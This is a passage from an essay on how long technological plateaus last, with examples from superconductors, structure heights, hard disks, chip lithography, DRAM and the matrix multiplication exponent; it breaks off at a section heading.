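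Under pressure, further records followed fairly quickly. A compound of lanthanum and hydrogen reached about 250 K. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, then reported that a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen superconducts at up to 298 K (room temperature) under about 2.6 million atmospheres. They had predicted the compound by computer before making it, and they credit such prediction methods with ending decades of slow progress on hydrogen compounds. Their samples were too small for the magnetic measurement that supported the 2015 claim, so they relied on zero resistance and on a fall in the critical temperature when they applied a magnetic field. Even if the 298 K claim fails, the plateau under pressure ended in 2015. At ordinary pressure, physicists have raised the record once since 1993.

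### Records that ran ahead of the trend

The KVLY-TV mast, a television mast in North Dakota, set the record for the tallest structure in 1963 at about 629 metres, which AI Impacts estimates was 20 years ahead of the earlier trend. Heninger dates the plateau in structure height from then until 2009, ending with the Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper in Dubai. This leaves out a Polish radio mast that reached about 646 metres in 1974 and collapsed in 1991. If that 3% gain counts, the 46 years split into waits of 11 and about 35 years.

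The height record for buildings has a different history. Taipei 101 put it 13 years ahead of trend in 2004, and the Burj Khalifa then added a jump equal to about 90 years of progress at the trend rate. Masts held the overall record for most of this time, so builders could put up taller offices without affecting it. Masts could therefore be on a plateau while buildings were not.

The intensity of artificial light followed a similar course on a much larger scale. Before 1943 the maximum grew by about half a percent a year. Argon flashes, bursts of light from an explosion in argon gas, then put the record roughly 1,000 years ahead of that trend, and it did not rise again for 17 years. The laser ended the plateau in 1960. Lasers multiplied the record by about ten billion over the next 16 years, but it did not rise between 1976 and 1995.

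Grace puts average growth over the 65 years after 1943 at 90% a year. But the record was flat for 36 of those years, and between 1960 and 1976 it more than quadrupled every year on average, so 90% would have been a poor forecast in either kind of period. In 1976, extending the trend of the previous 16 years by another 16 would have produced a forecast that was wrong by a factor of ten billion, while a forecast of no change would have been right until 1995. The no-change forecast also did well in Sood and colleagues' five-year test, though here it held for nearly two decades.

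Jumps came before other long standstills too. The SS Great Eastern of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and on many measures it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger one. The jump to 93 K in superconductors came a year before Heninger's plateau starts. One reason to expect this pattern is that when one system is far ahead, others can improve for decades without surpassing it. The Great Eastern was too large for the demand of its day and never filled its cargo holds, so other shipbuilders had little reason to match it at once, and ordinary ships could keep growing while it held the record.

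The length of a plateau hardly matches how many years the jump was ahead of the trend, though the two would be equal if ordinary progress continued at its old rate. The television mast was 20 years ahead, and its record lasted 46 years by Heninger's reading. Argon flashes were 1,000 years ahead and had a plateau of 17 years, while the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead and had a plateau of about 40. Estimates of how far a system was ahead also depend on the assumed trend. Naval ships had been growing at an increasing rate, and if the trend includes that acceleration, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The pattern may also be weaker in technologies that AI Impacts did not pick for their jumps.

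Grace describes a plateau far longer than any in Heninger's table. The Egyptians raised the height of the tallest structure to 146.5 metres in about a century of pyramid building. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and nothing exceeded the Egyptian record by more than 20% until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. Heninger starts his reading of this series in 1950 because the earlier data are sparse and show no clear trend. That choice is defensible, but adding a single plateau of 3,900 years to his 18 would raise their average from 21 years to about 225.

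Progress can also go unnoticed when a technology must reach some threshold before it can affect a metric. Aeroplanes improved for 16 years after 1903 without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A forecaster who watched only the crossing record would have had no warning. The same thing could happen during a plateau, although this case wasn't one, because liners had been getting faster in the meantime. Grace thinks a similar jump, by the first intercontinental missiles, was predictable for anyone who followed rocket speeds as well as plane speeds.

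### How long do inventions wait?

Some plateaus continue after the technology needed to end them is available. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for about a month in 1858, and the second began working in 1866. The first had already shown that messages could get through, so most of the delay was apparently due to a lack of support. Cyrus Field, a businessman, led all five attempts and kept raising money for them. Grace suspects that his persistence may have changed the date by years.

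In *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (Construction Physics, 2026), Brian Potter tried to find out how common such delays are. He begins with the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Physicists had known about stimulated emission, the process it depends on, for over 30 years, and engineers knew about feedback oscillators. Charles Townes combined the two in 1951. The historian Joan Bromberg, whom Potter quotes, thinks American physicists and engineers had not known enough about each other's work to do so sooner. If they had, the light-intensity plateau that the laser ended in 1960 might have been shorter.

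Potter asked Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7 how much earlier each of 190 major inventions could have appeared. An invention counted as possible once an inventor with a well-equipped workshop of the period and a team of highly skilled engineers and craftsmen could have built a working example within five years, using the knowledge and technology of the time. The team could experiment and could build one missing component if it was simple enough, but they could not discover new science. The electric motor, for example, was not possible until Hans Christian Ørsted observed that a current creates a magnetic field.

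For each invention, the model gave an earlier date, when the team could have succeeded with some luck and charitable assumptions, and a later date, when several independent teams would probably have succeeded. It dated 166 inventions and excluded 24, mostly scientific discoveries such as X-rays or lucky accidents such as the dye mauve.

To check the model's answers, Potter had it find a reliable source for every verifiable claim about 20 inventions, then looked at the sources himself. About 97% of the claims held up. This check covered names and dates but not whether the model had identified what was holding an invention back, so Potter also read its answers on several inventions he knew well. One was the Fleming valve of 1904, an early radio component that lets current through in only one direction. According to the model's answer, the valve depended on an effect Thomas Edison noticed in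 his lamps in 1883. The answer put the earliest plausible date for the invention between 1883 and 1890, and the date when it would have become straightforward in the late 1890s. The wait was therefore 14 to 21 years by the first standard and less than ten by the second.

Potter concludes from the results that we wait "mostly not very long". Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) draws the same conclusion and presents it as reassuring. Its example is the aeroplane, which needed an engine powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so powered flight was feasible from the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But a delay of about 15 years is short only by the standards of the history of invention, and seven of Heninger's 18 plateaus were shorter.

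If Potter is right, most of a plateau of several decades is usually spent waiting for missing knowledge or technology, and less of it waiting for someone to use it. This fits Ayres's view that barriers often lie in neighbouring fields, and would make progress in those fields worth watching. Superconducting hydrides fit less neatly, because the basic idea was already 47 years old when experimenters reached 203 K. Whether they could have done it much sooner depends on when high-pressure equipment and methods for predicting compounds became good enough.

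Potter's waits may be too short as a guide to plateaus, for three reasons. The model's estimates may be biased toward the dates when the inventions actually appeared, because it had access to those dates. The list contains only things that people eventually invented, so it omits anything that has been possible for decades but that nobody has yet made. Potter also counts the first working example, even if it was not useful. He dates the ballpoint pen to John Loud's 1888 version, although practical ballpoints appeared only in the 1930s, so his measure leaves out a delay of more than forty years that a metric of practical performance would include.

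## How long have plateaus lasted in computing hardware?

Hardware makers publish specifications for nearly every product, so slowdowns in computing are easier to date than the ones Heninger read off graphs. Four of the best known each lasted about 15 years or more, in processor clock speed, hard-disk density, memory chip capacity, and the wavelength of the light used to print chips. The wavelength stayed constant, but the other three metrics kept improving slowly, so whether they plateaued depends on how slow growth must be to count as a plateau. In each case a closely related measure kept improving fast, and a buyer who tracked that measure instead would hardly have noticed a slowdown.

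### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it completes per second. Intel's 80386 ran at 16 megahertz in 1985, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) in late 2004, an increase of about 33% a year. At that pace, processors would have passed 1,000 GHz by 2025.

The growth relied on Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard described in 1974. If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor S and lowers every voltage by the same factor, the transistor takes up 1/S² of the area, so S² times as many fit on a chip. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, falls to 1/S. The energy of one switching operation is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 1/S³. The transistor can also switch S times as often, so its power (energy times frequency) falls to 1/S². With S² times as many transistors, each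 drawing 1/S² of the power, the chip runs no hotter than before.

Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame also give the factors for a transistor that shrinks while its voltage stays the same. The table applies both sets of factors to one typical generation, with S = 1.4.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
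| Energy per switching operation | × 0.36 | × 0.71 |
| Highest possible clock speed | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Power per unit area at that speed | × 1 | × 2.7 |

With a fixed voltage, power per unit area rises by 40% a generation even if designers leave the clock speed alone.

Voltages stopped falling because of leakage current. A transistor switches on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through below the threshold, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) gives an example in which lowering the threshold by only about 0.16 volts increases leakage a hundredfold. The leakage comes from the thermal motion of electrons, which depends on temperature rather than transistor size, so engineers cannot reduce that motion by making transistors smaller. Once they had to hold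 the threshold steady, lowering the supply voltage saved energy but made the transistor slower. Horowitz and colleagues find that supply voltage fell slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre generation onwards.

Current also leaked through the thin insulating layer under the gate. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the layer's practical minimum thickness at about seven atoms, below which significant current gets through. Manufacturers got around this by switching to insulators such as hafnium oxide around 2007. Clock speeds still didn't start rising quickly again, because the threshold problem remained.

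Designers had also raised clock speeds well beyond what faster transistors alone would have allowed, largely through pipelining. Pipelining splits the handling of each instruction into short stages so that less has to be done in each cycle. The 80386 had two stages and the last Pentium 4s had more than 30. Without such design changes, processors would still have run at only about 500 megahertz in the early 2010s. After 2004 designers went back to shorter pipelines, and the gains from faster transistors went into offsetting the resulting loss of clock speed. The plateau after the television mast of 1963 began in a similar way.

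Engineers knew about the threshold problem long before it stopped them. Dennard pointed out in his 1974 paper that not all voltages could scale. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* describes 1995 design guidelines in which Davari, Dennard and Shahidi explained both kinds of leakage and judged that they would cause relatively little trouble up to 2004. The guidelines covered no later years, so they weren't a forecast that clock speeds would stall in 2004. They fit Ayres's view that people can foresee a barrier without being able to say when they will reach it.

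Whether the clock-speed plateau has ended depends on how large a gain is needed to end it. Intel's Core i7-4790K of 2014 ran at 4.0 GHz, or 4.4 GHz in short bursts, which Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* calls only marginally faster than the Pentium 4 of 2004. In 2024 Intel sold a desktop chip with a base speed of 3.2 GHz and a burst speed of 6.2 GHz, and AMD's fastest desktop chips of 2025 peak at 5.7 GHz. IBM's mainframe processors ran at 5.5 GHz in both 2012 and 2025. Intel's desktop plateau ended in 2014, after ten years, if a 10% gain in burst speed is enough, but it has lasted nearly 22 years and continues if clock speed has to double.

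Total throughput, the number of calculations a chip can do per second, kept rising all the while. Horowitz and colleagues explain that adding cores helped because two units at half speed do the same work as one at full speed but use less power, since slower circuits need less energy for each operation. Graphics processors take this approach furthest. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006 had 128 small cores at 1.35 GHz, and its RTX 5090 of 2025 has 21,760 at about 2.4 GHz. That is 170 times as many cores running 1.8 times as fast, so peak throughput rose about 300-fold, or about 37% a year. The newer card also draws nearly four times as much power, so efficiency improved less than throughput.

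The gain is available only to programs that split into many parallel parts, as graphics and neural networks do. Strictly sequential programs sped up more slowly after 2004, but their slowdown was smaller than the one in clock speed because designers kept increasing the work a single core does in each cycle.

### Hard disks

A hard disk's areal density is the number of bits it stores per square inch, each in a small patch of magnetic grains. IBM's first disk drive, in 1956, had an areal density of 2,000. Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in* dates the first product with 1 terabit (a trillion bits) per square inch to 2014, and puts average growth up to 2015 at 41% a year. Lantz (2024), in *The Future of Tape*, breaks down the period since 1991 as follows (the doubling times are calculated from his rates).

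| Period | Growth in density of disks on sale, per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | 55% | 1.6 |
| 1998–2002 | 108% | 0.9 |
| 2003–2009 | 39% | 2.1 |
| 2009–2018 | 7.6% | 9.5 |
| 2018–2023 | 2.6% | 27 |

Lantz leads tape research at IBM and has an interest in making disks look bad, but the Computer History Museum also reports single-digit growth since about 2010. Sood and colleagues found short waits for magnetic storage, but their data end in 2009, before the slowdown. The slowdown was abrupt. *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (2012) reports that perpendicular recording, which magnetises each bit at right angles to the disk surface, had just raised density from 130 to 520 gigabits per square inch in less than four years.

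Three requirements conflict when bits get smaller. A clean signal needs many grains per bit, so the grains must shrink too. But very small grains can flip through thermal motion and corrupt the data. Engineers can prevent this with a magnetic material that is harder to flip, but then the write head needs a stronger field, and no known material can produce a much stronger one. Magnetic tape obeys the same physics, but its bits are far larger. Lantz reports 34% annual growth for tape on sale between 1994 and 2018, which suggests that disks slowed because they were near a limit rather than because engineers had run out of ways to improve magnetic recording in general.

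Growth in disk drive capacity slowed much less than growth in density. Tom's Hardware notes that the largest drives went from 10 terabytes (TB) in 2016 to 20 TB in 2021, about 15% a year, while density stayed at around 1.1 terabits per square inch for several years. Manufacturers filled the drives with helium, which causes less turbulence than air, and fitted nine disks instead of seven. They also stopped advertising density. The extra disks cost more, though, and by 2024 Lantz thought a standard case had effectively no room for more.

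Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) gets around the conflict by making the material easy to flip only for an instant. A laser in the write head heats a tiny spot, the head writes the bit, and the spot cools in about a nanosecond. The Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* traces the idea to a patent that engineers at the electronics company RCA filed in 1954. Seagate, one of the largest disk makers, began work on it in the late 1990s. *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014) mentions a first recording demonstration in 2009, at 250 gigabits per square inch, less than half the density of disks then on sale. By 2012 Seagate had reached 1 terabit per square inch in the laboratory, more than conventional recording had achieved.

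Turning the demonstration into a product took about another 12 years. Seagate needed glass disks, a new magnetic layer and new heads, and the parts that focus the heat had to survive years of use. In *Why Hard Drives Are Here to Stay (For Now)*, Seagate's Re told Enterprise Storage Forum that HAMR should be in products in 2018, but select customers received qualification samples only in 2022. According to Lantz, 30 TB HAMR drives were shipping in volume by March 2024. They hold 3 TB per disk, compared with 2.4 TB for the best conventional drives. Volume production therefore came about 70 years after the patent, a longer wait than the 47 years for superconducting hydrides.

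The industry's forecasts were also far too optimistic. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) describes an industry roadmap that projected density would grow 30% a year, reaching 10 terabits per square inch and allowing 100 TB drives by 2025. Seagate's density is now somewhat above 2 terabits per square inch, according to Physics World's *Hot time for hard disks* (which prints terabytes but evidently means terabits). The largest HAMR drives hold 44 TB, and two operators of very large data centres were using them in production by March 2026, according to Blocks and Files' *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler* (2026).

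Density has nonetheless started rising again. It rose from 2.4 TB per disk in 2023 to more than 4 TB in 2026, which is about 20% a year, roughly half the old long-run rate. Trantham (2024), of Seagate, forecast 5 TB per disk in 2027, and in July 2026 the company was still on course for that, according to TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (2026). Seagate's past forecasts are a reason for caution about the date.

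HAMR may not account for all of the growth in hard drive capacity. Western Digital was qualifying a 40 TB drive without it in early 2026 and thinks improved conventional recording can reach 60 TB, according to *Western Digital blows hard disk drive future wide open* (Blocks and Files, 2026). The 40 TB drive overlaps its tracks like roof shingles, which makes rewriting slower, and the company's largest conventional drive without overlaps held 30 TB. Western Digital expects to ship HAMR drives in volume in the first half of 2027, according to Bao Yilong's report on its October 2026 earnings call.

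The length of the plateau depends heavily on the rule used to define it. Growth stayed below 10% a year for 15 years, from 2009 until about 2024. Density took about ten years to double from its 2009 level of about 570 gigabits, a figure calculated back from the 1,260 that Lantz gives for 2023. If a plateau ends once density is 10% above its starting level, none of this period counts as a long plateau, because even growth of 2.6% a year reaches that level in less than four years. Measuring laboratory demonstrations would give a different result again, because they improved by 16% a year from 2008 to 2015, twice as fast as products.

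### The light that prints chips

Chip makers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto silicon with a light-sensitive coating. The finest pattern they can print in one exposure has a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of

half-pitch = k₁ · λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k₁ reflects the quality of the process and cannot go below 0.25. A shorter wavelength gives finer patterns directly. The industry moved from 436 nanometres to 365, then to 248 in the 1990s and to 193 by about 2003.

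The shortest wavelength of light used to print commercial chips stayed at 193 nanometres for 15 years. Manufacturers had planned to go to 157 nanometres next, but that required calcium fluoride lenses, which were very hard to make, and Intel dropped the plan in 2003. The next wavelength to reach production was 13.5 nanometres, in the extreme ultraviolet (EUV). Samsung began production with it in October 2018, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC followed in 2019.

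Circuits kept shrinking throughout. Intel used 193-nanometre light to print transistor gates 260 nanometres apart in 2003 and 54 nanometres apart in the process it brought to volume production in 2019. Manufacturers put water between the lens and the silicon, which raised the numerical aperture from 0.93 to 1.35 and lowered the limit in the formula from 52 nanometres to 36. To go below that, they split a pattern into two or more steps and interleaved the results. Each extra step added cost and chances for error. Intel's 2019 process arrived several years late, and the company partly blamed the number of patterning steps.

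Feature sizes in the two decades after 1995 confirm Henderson's finding that lithography's slowdown was temporary. A forecaster who tracked only wavelength would have seen no progress at all, even though the industry was still advancing.

EUV took about three decades to develop. Hiroo Kinoshita and his colleagues at the Japanese company NTT projected the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s. A group of American chip makers began funding development in 1997, hoping to use it within about a decade, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, delivered prototypes in 2006. The biggest obstacle was brightness. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum, and each mirror loses about 30% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left. ASML makes the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second, and didn't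 reach the roughly 250 watts that chip makers needed for production until 2017.

The wavelength has not changed since 2018, so the current wait has already lasted about eight years. ASML is again improving the numerical aperture instead, from 0.33 to 0.55, which lowers the resolution limit from about 10 nanometres to 6. The memory maker SK hynix announced in September 2025 that it had installed the first 0.55-aperture machine intended for volume production.

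### Memory chips

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), a computer's working memory, holds each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. Samsung announced a 64-kilobit chip in 1983, a 4-gigabit chip in 2009 and a 32-gigabit chip in 2023. Capacity per chip grew by about 53% a year for the first 26 years and then by about 15% a year. Chips differ in area, so these figures are only a rough guide to density, but Micron's figures for bits per wafer also suggest slow recent growth. The company said in February 2025 that its latest process fitted over 30% more bits on a wafer than its previous one, from 2022, which is roughly 12% a year.

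The capacitor is the main problem. The chip refreshes its charge many times a second, but some leaks away between refreshes, and enough must remain for the chip to tell a one from a zero. As each cell's area shrinks, manufacturers preserve the charge by making the capacitor taller and thinner, which gets harder with every generation. The access transistor must also leak very little, so it has the same threshold problem as a processor. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* quotes an early warning that the problem was "of particular concern" for small dynamic memory circuits.

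Flash memory, which keeps its data without power, ran into a comparable limit but avoided a long slowdown. In *Technology Roadmap Comparisons for TAPE, HDD, and NAND Flash*, Fontana, Decad and Hetzler (2012) warned that flash cells were approaching the smallest features manufacturers could print, and expected tape density to grow faster. The warning was reasonable for flash chips with a single layer of cells, as they had then, but manufacturers raised density further by stacking layers. Samsung began producing flash with 24 layers in 2013, and in 2025 SK hynix began mass production of a 321-layer chip that stores 2 terabits, 64 times as much as Samsung's largest DRAM chip of 2023.

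Stacking suits flash because manufacturers can deposit all the layers and then etch deep holes through the whole stack, forming cells in every layer at once, so an extra layer adds fairly little cost. DRAM is harder to stack this way because each cell needs a capacitor as well as a transistor, and a tall capacitor leaves no room for another cell above it. Manufacturers are working on ways to lay the capacitor on its side. Meanwhile, they stack finished DRAM chips, up to 12 or 16 in the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors. This fits more memory in a given space but does little to lower the cost per bit, because they still make every chip separately.

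Stacking did not restore the old pace of growth everywhere. In an abstract that Pelletier (2017) reprints in *Moore's Law Realities for Recording Systems and Memory Storage Components*, Fontana and Decad conclude from nine years of data that the density of storage components, including flash, no longer doubled every two years. They wrote this four years after stacking began. Flash did not stall, but DRAM and flash both show that growth can resume or continue more slowly than before.

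DRAM never stopped improving for long, and with a threshold of 10% it had no significant plateau. The table therefore gives two lengths for each case: how long people in the industry would usually say the slowdown lasted, and how long the metric took to double (for wavelength, to halve).

| Metric | At the start | At the end, or latest | Length of slowdown | Time to double or halve | Main cause | What ended it |
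|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed of desktop processors | 3.8 GHz (2004) | 5.7 GHz in bursts (AMD, 2025); peak of 6.2 GHz (Intel, 2024) | Nearly 22 years | At least 22 years | Leakage current, and the heat that results when voltage cannot fall | Still running |
| Density of hard disks on sale | About 570 gigabits per square inch (2009) | 1,260 (2023); over 2,000 with HAMR | About 15 years | About 10 years | Small magnetic grains lose their data | HAMR, in volume from about 2024 |
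| Shortest wavelength in chip production | 193 nanometres (2003) | 13.5 nanometres (2018) | 15 years | 15 years | No practical lenses for 157 nanometres, and too little EUV light | EUV machines |
| Capacity of a DRAM chip | 4 gigabits (2009) | 32 gigabits (2023) | About 17 years | About 5 years on average | Capacitors are hard to shrink | Slow growth continues |

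## How long have plateaus lasted in algorithms and software?

Algorithms don't face physical limits such as heat and leaking current, but the best known algorithm for a problem can also go decades without improvement. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and a better one lets the same computer do more. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) has the broadest data on how often better ones appear. It draws on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, and groups the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem, such as putting a list in order.

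Their metric is worst-case asymptotic complexity, which describes how fast the number of steps grows with the input size, n, for the hardest input of each size. Doubling a large n roughly quadruples the steps an O(n²) algorithm needs and roughly doubles the steps an O(n) algorithm needs. A new algorithm counts as an improvement only if it slows this growth, so one that runs ten times faster on every input but has the same growth does not count. Algorithms that give only approximate answers do not count either.

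One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed this problem in 1977 with an O(n³) algorithm. He and others soon brought the running time down to O(n²) and O(n log n), and in 1982 to O(n). No algorithm can improve on O(n), because it has to look at all n numbers. The family has been on a plateau for more than 40 years, with a hazard rate of zero.

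Each algorithm family had an average of 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because the first algorithm needed exponentially many steps and a later one did not. For inputs of a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year, but such averages spread a few large jumps over decades. For example, the time needed to build an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, fell from exponential to O(n³) and then to O(n log n) within 1971, and it had not improved again 50 years later.

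Sherry and Thompson do not report how long algorithm families waited between improvements, but their figures allow a rough estimate. During the 1970s, 34% of the algorithm families already known improved. That is a hazard rate of about 4% a year, or an average wait of about 25 years. The share fell in later decades, so the waits must have grown longer. For larger jumps, they give yearly rates of 1.55% from cubic to quadratic growth and 0.5% from quadratic to linear. At constant rates, the average waits would be about 65 and 200 years.

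All these rates include algorithm families that have already reached their optimum, so families that can still improve should do so at higher rates. The slowdown after the 1970s may also have happened because families had reached their optimum, but Sherry and Thompson think researchers may have used up the easy ideas or moved to approximate methods. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

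### Some famous waits

The table lists four well-known records, one of them counted under two rules. They are well known partly because they lasted so long, so their average length is weak evidence about algorithms in general.

| Metric | Earlier record | What ended the wait | Wait in years | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling-salesman guarantee | 1.5 times the shortest route (1976) | Slightly better guarantee (2020) | 44 | At least 10⁻³⁶ |
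| Shortest paths in sparse directed networks | n log n (1987 at the latest) | n log^(2/3) n (2025) | At least 38 | About threefold for a billion points, ignoring constants |
| Multiplications for two 4×4 matrices | 49 (1969) | 48 (2025) | 56 | 2% |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication, any gain | 2.376 (1990) | Andrew Stothers's bound (2010) | 20 | About 0.002 |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication, gain of at least 0.01 | 2.376 (1990) | OpenAI's bound of 2.25 (2026) | 36 | About 0.13 |

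The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. No known algorithm solves it quickly in every case, so researchers look for fast methods that guarantee a trip close to the shortest. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found one whose trips are at most 1.5 times the shortest length, and *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) gives the short proof. The method joins the points into the shortest possible tree, then pairs up the points where an odd number of branches meet. The tree is no longer than the shortest round trip, and the pairing adds at most half that trip's length.

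Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved the guarantee in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (2020), but they could prove a gain of only about 10⁻³⁶. If the best route were as long as the observable universe is wide, the improvement would be about a nanometre. The new method may do much better in practice, since they knew of no example where its expected route was more than 4/3 as long as the best one. Researchers had also made progress on special cases during the 44 years, such as lowering the ratio to 1.4 when distances come from counting links in a network.

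Progress on shortest paths was held back by the assumption that an algorithm had to sort the points in a network by distance. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm finds the shortest route from one point to every other by dealing with the points in order of distance, nearest first. This also sorts them, and sorting n items takes about n log n comparisons. In a sparse network, where each point has only a few connections, sorting accounts for most of the work, a limit known as the "sorting barrier". But the problem requires only the distances, not a sorted list. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*, were the first to beat Dijkstra's bound for directed networks, whose connections can be one-way, by computing the distances without fully sorting the points.

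*A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) reports that the barrier had already been broken in 2023 for networks of two-way connections, and it lowers the 2023 bound further. For a billion points, the 2025 result reduces the logarithmic factor from about 30 to about 10. However, its algorithm is considerably more complicated than Dijkstra's, and the extra work could easily cancel that threefold gain.

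### How matrix multiplication got stuck, and what freed it

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook method of multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so we can split a large matrix into four blocks, split each block into four again, and use his method at every level. Each doubling of n multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the total grows as n^2.81, because 2^2.81 ≈ 7. In general, a method that multiplies v×v matrices with r multiplications gives an exponent of log r / log v.

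Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For ordinary numbers, nobody found a method with fewer that also worked on blocks of a larger matrix until 2025, when AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and revise programs, found one with 48. This method needed complex numbers, but other researchers soon removed that requirement in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that works in any number system that allows division by 2, but does not claim that this version runs faster on a real computer. Arithmetic modulo 2 does not allow that division, but AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had already found a method with 47 multiplications for that case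 in 2022.

Used recursively, the method with 48 multiplications gives an exponent of 2.792, which was not a record. By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had shown by a less direct method that the exponent is at most 2.376. François Le Gall's *Faster Algorithms for Rectangular Matrix Multiplication* (2012) describes the results of Stothers and Virginia Vassilevska Williams as the first improvement in over twenty years. Vassilevska Williams reached 2.3727. Even if the constants hidden by the O notation had stayed the same, a matrix would need more than ten trillion rows for this improvement to save 10% of the work.

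Progress was slow because researchers kept returning to the same starting point. For decades, every record came from the laser method, which Strassen devised in 1986 to extract matrix products from a chosen identity. From 1990, that identity was Coppersmith and Winograd's. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024) cites a 2015 proof that the usual way of applying the method to this identity could never bring the matrix multiplication exponent below 2.3078. Researchers still spent about a decade trying to get closer to that limit. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026), Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues tuned about 7 million parameters, up from about 25,000 in earlier work, and lowered the bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

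In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found with an unreleased model, that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This improvement was about 25 times as large as all earlier gains since 1990 combined. The proof starts from the fact that polynomials can be multiplied with few multiplications of numbers. If two polynomials have a and b coefficients, the schoolbook method takes ab multiplications, but a + b − 1 are enough. We can evaluate both polynomials at that many points, multiply the values, and find the polynomial that passes through the results.

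The remaining problem was to get matrix products out of polynomial products. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, isolates the central trick and generalises it. Suppose that we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P_(c+1). Instead of multiplying A by each of them, we multiply it by the c differences

E_j = P_j − z·P_(j+1),

where z is the polynomials' variable. We then shift each result by one more power of z than the last and add them all up. The terms in the middle cancel, which leaves A·P₁ − z^c·A·P_(c+1). If c is large enough, the two remaining products do not overlap, so we can read off A·P₁ and work out the others one after another.

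We now have c + 1 products for c multiplications, but have saved nothing, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the polynomials it combines. The gain comes from the empty space between the two remaining products. OpenAI's construction puts part of a further product there, scaled by a symbol ε so that it drops out everywhere else. We then get c + 2 results for c multiplications, which more than pays for the extra length. Pass repeats the trick in many variables to multiply the saving, and can get as close as he likes to the exponent

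(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is 2.367, which is already better than the laser method ever achieved. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 9/4.

*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) traces the older tools in its proof to work by Schönhage, Strassen, and Coppersmith and Winograd between 1981 and 1990. The breakthrough therefore probably did not depend on progress in another field, which is what Potter's estimates for inventions would lead us to expect. It seems that nobody combined the available tools in the right way for 36 years.

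Mathematicians outside OpenAI have checked the result thoroughly. Pass gives a constructive proof, and Doğan and colleagues give one that holds over every field (the relevant kind of number system). *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) also gives a proof over every field, and proves that no combination of its ingredients can go below 9/4.

On 24 November OpenAI claimed that no algorithm for matrix multiplication can do better. The computer-checked version of its proof covers only calculations without division, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. The proof also relies on a new lower bound for circuits, which specialists had not yet confirmed when Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* appeared in December. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit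 of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the true exponent is 2. OpenAI's result would make the exponent's plateau permanent, whereas Sun's claim would leave much room for improvement.

### Improvements that matter in practice

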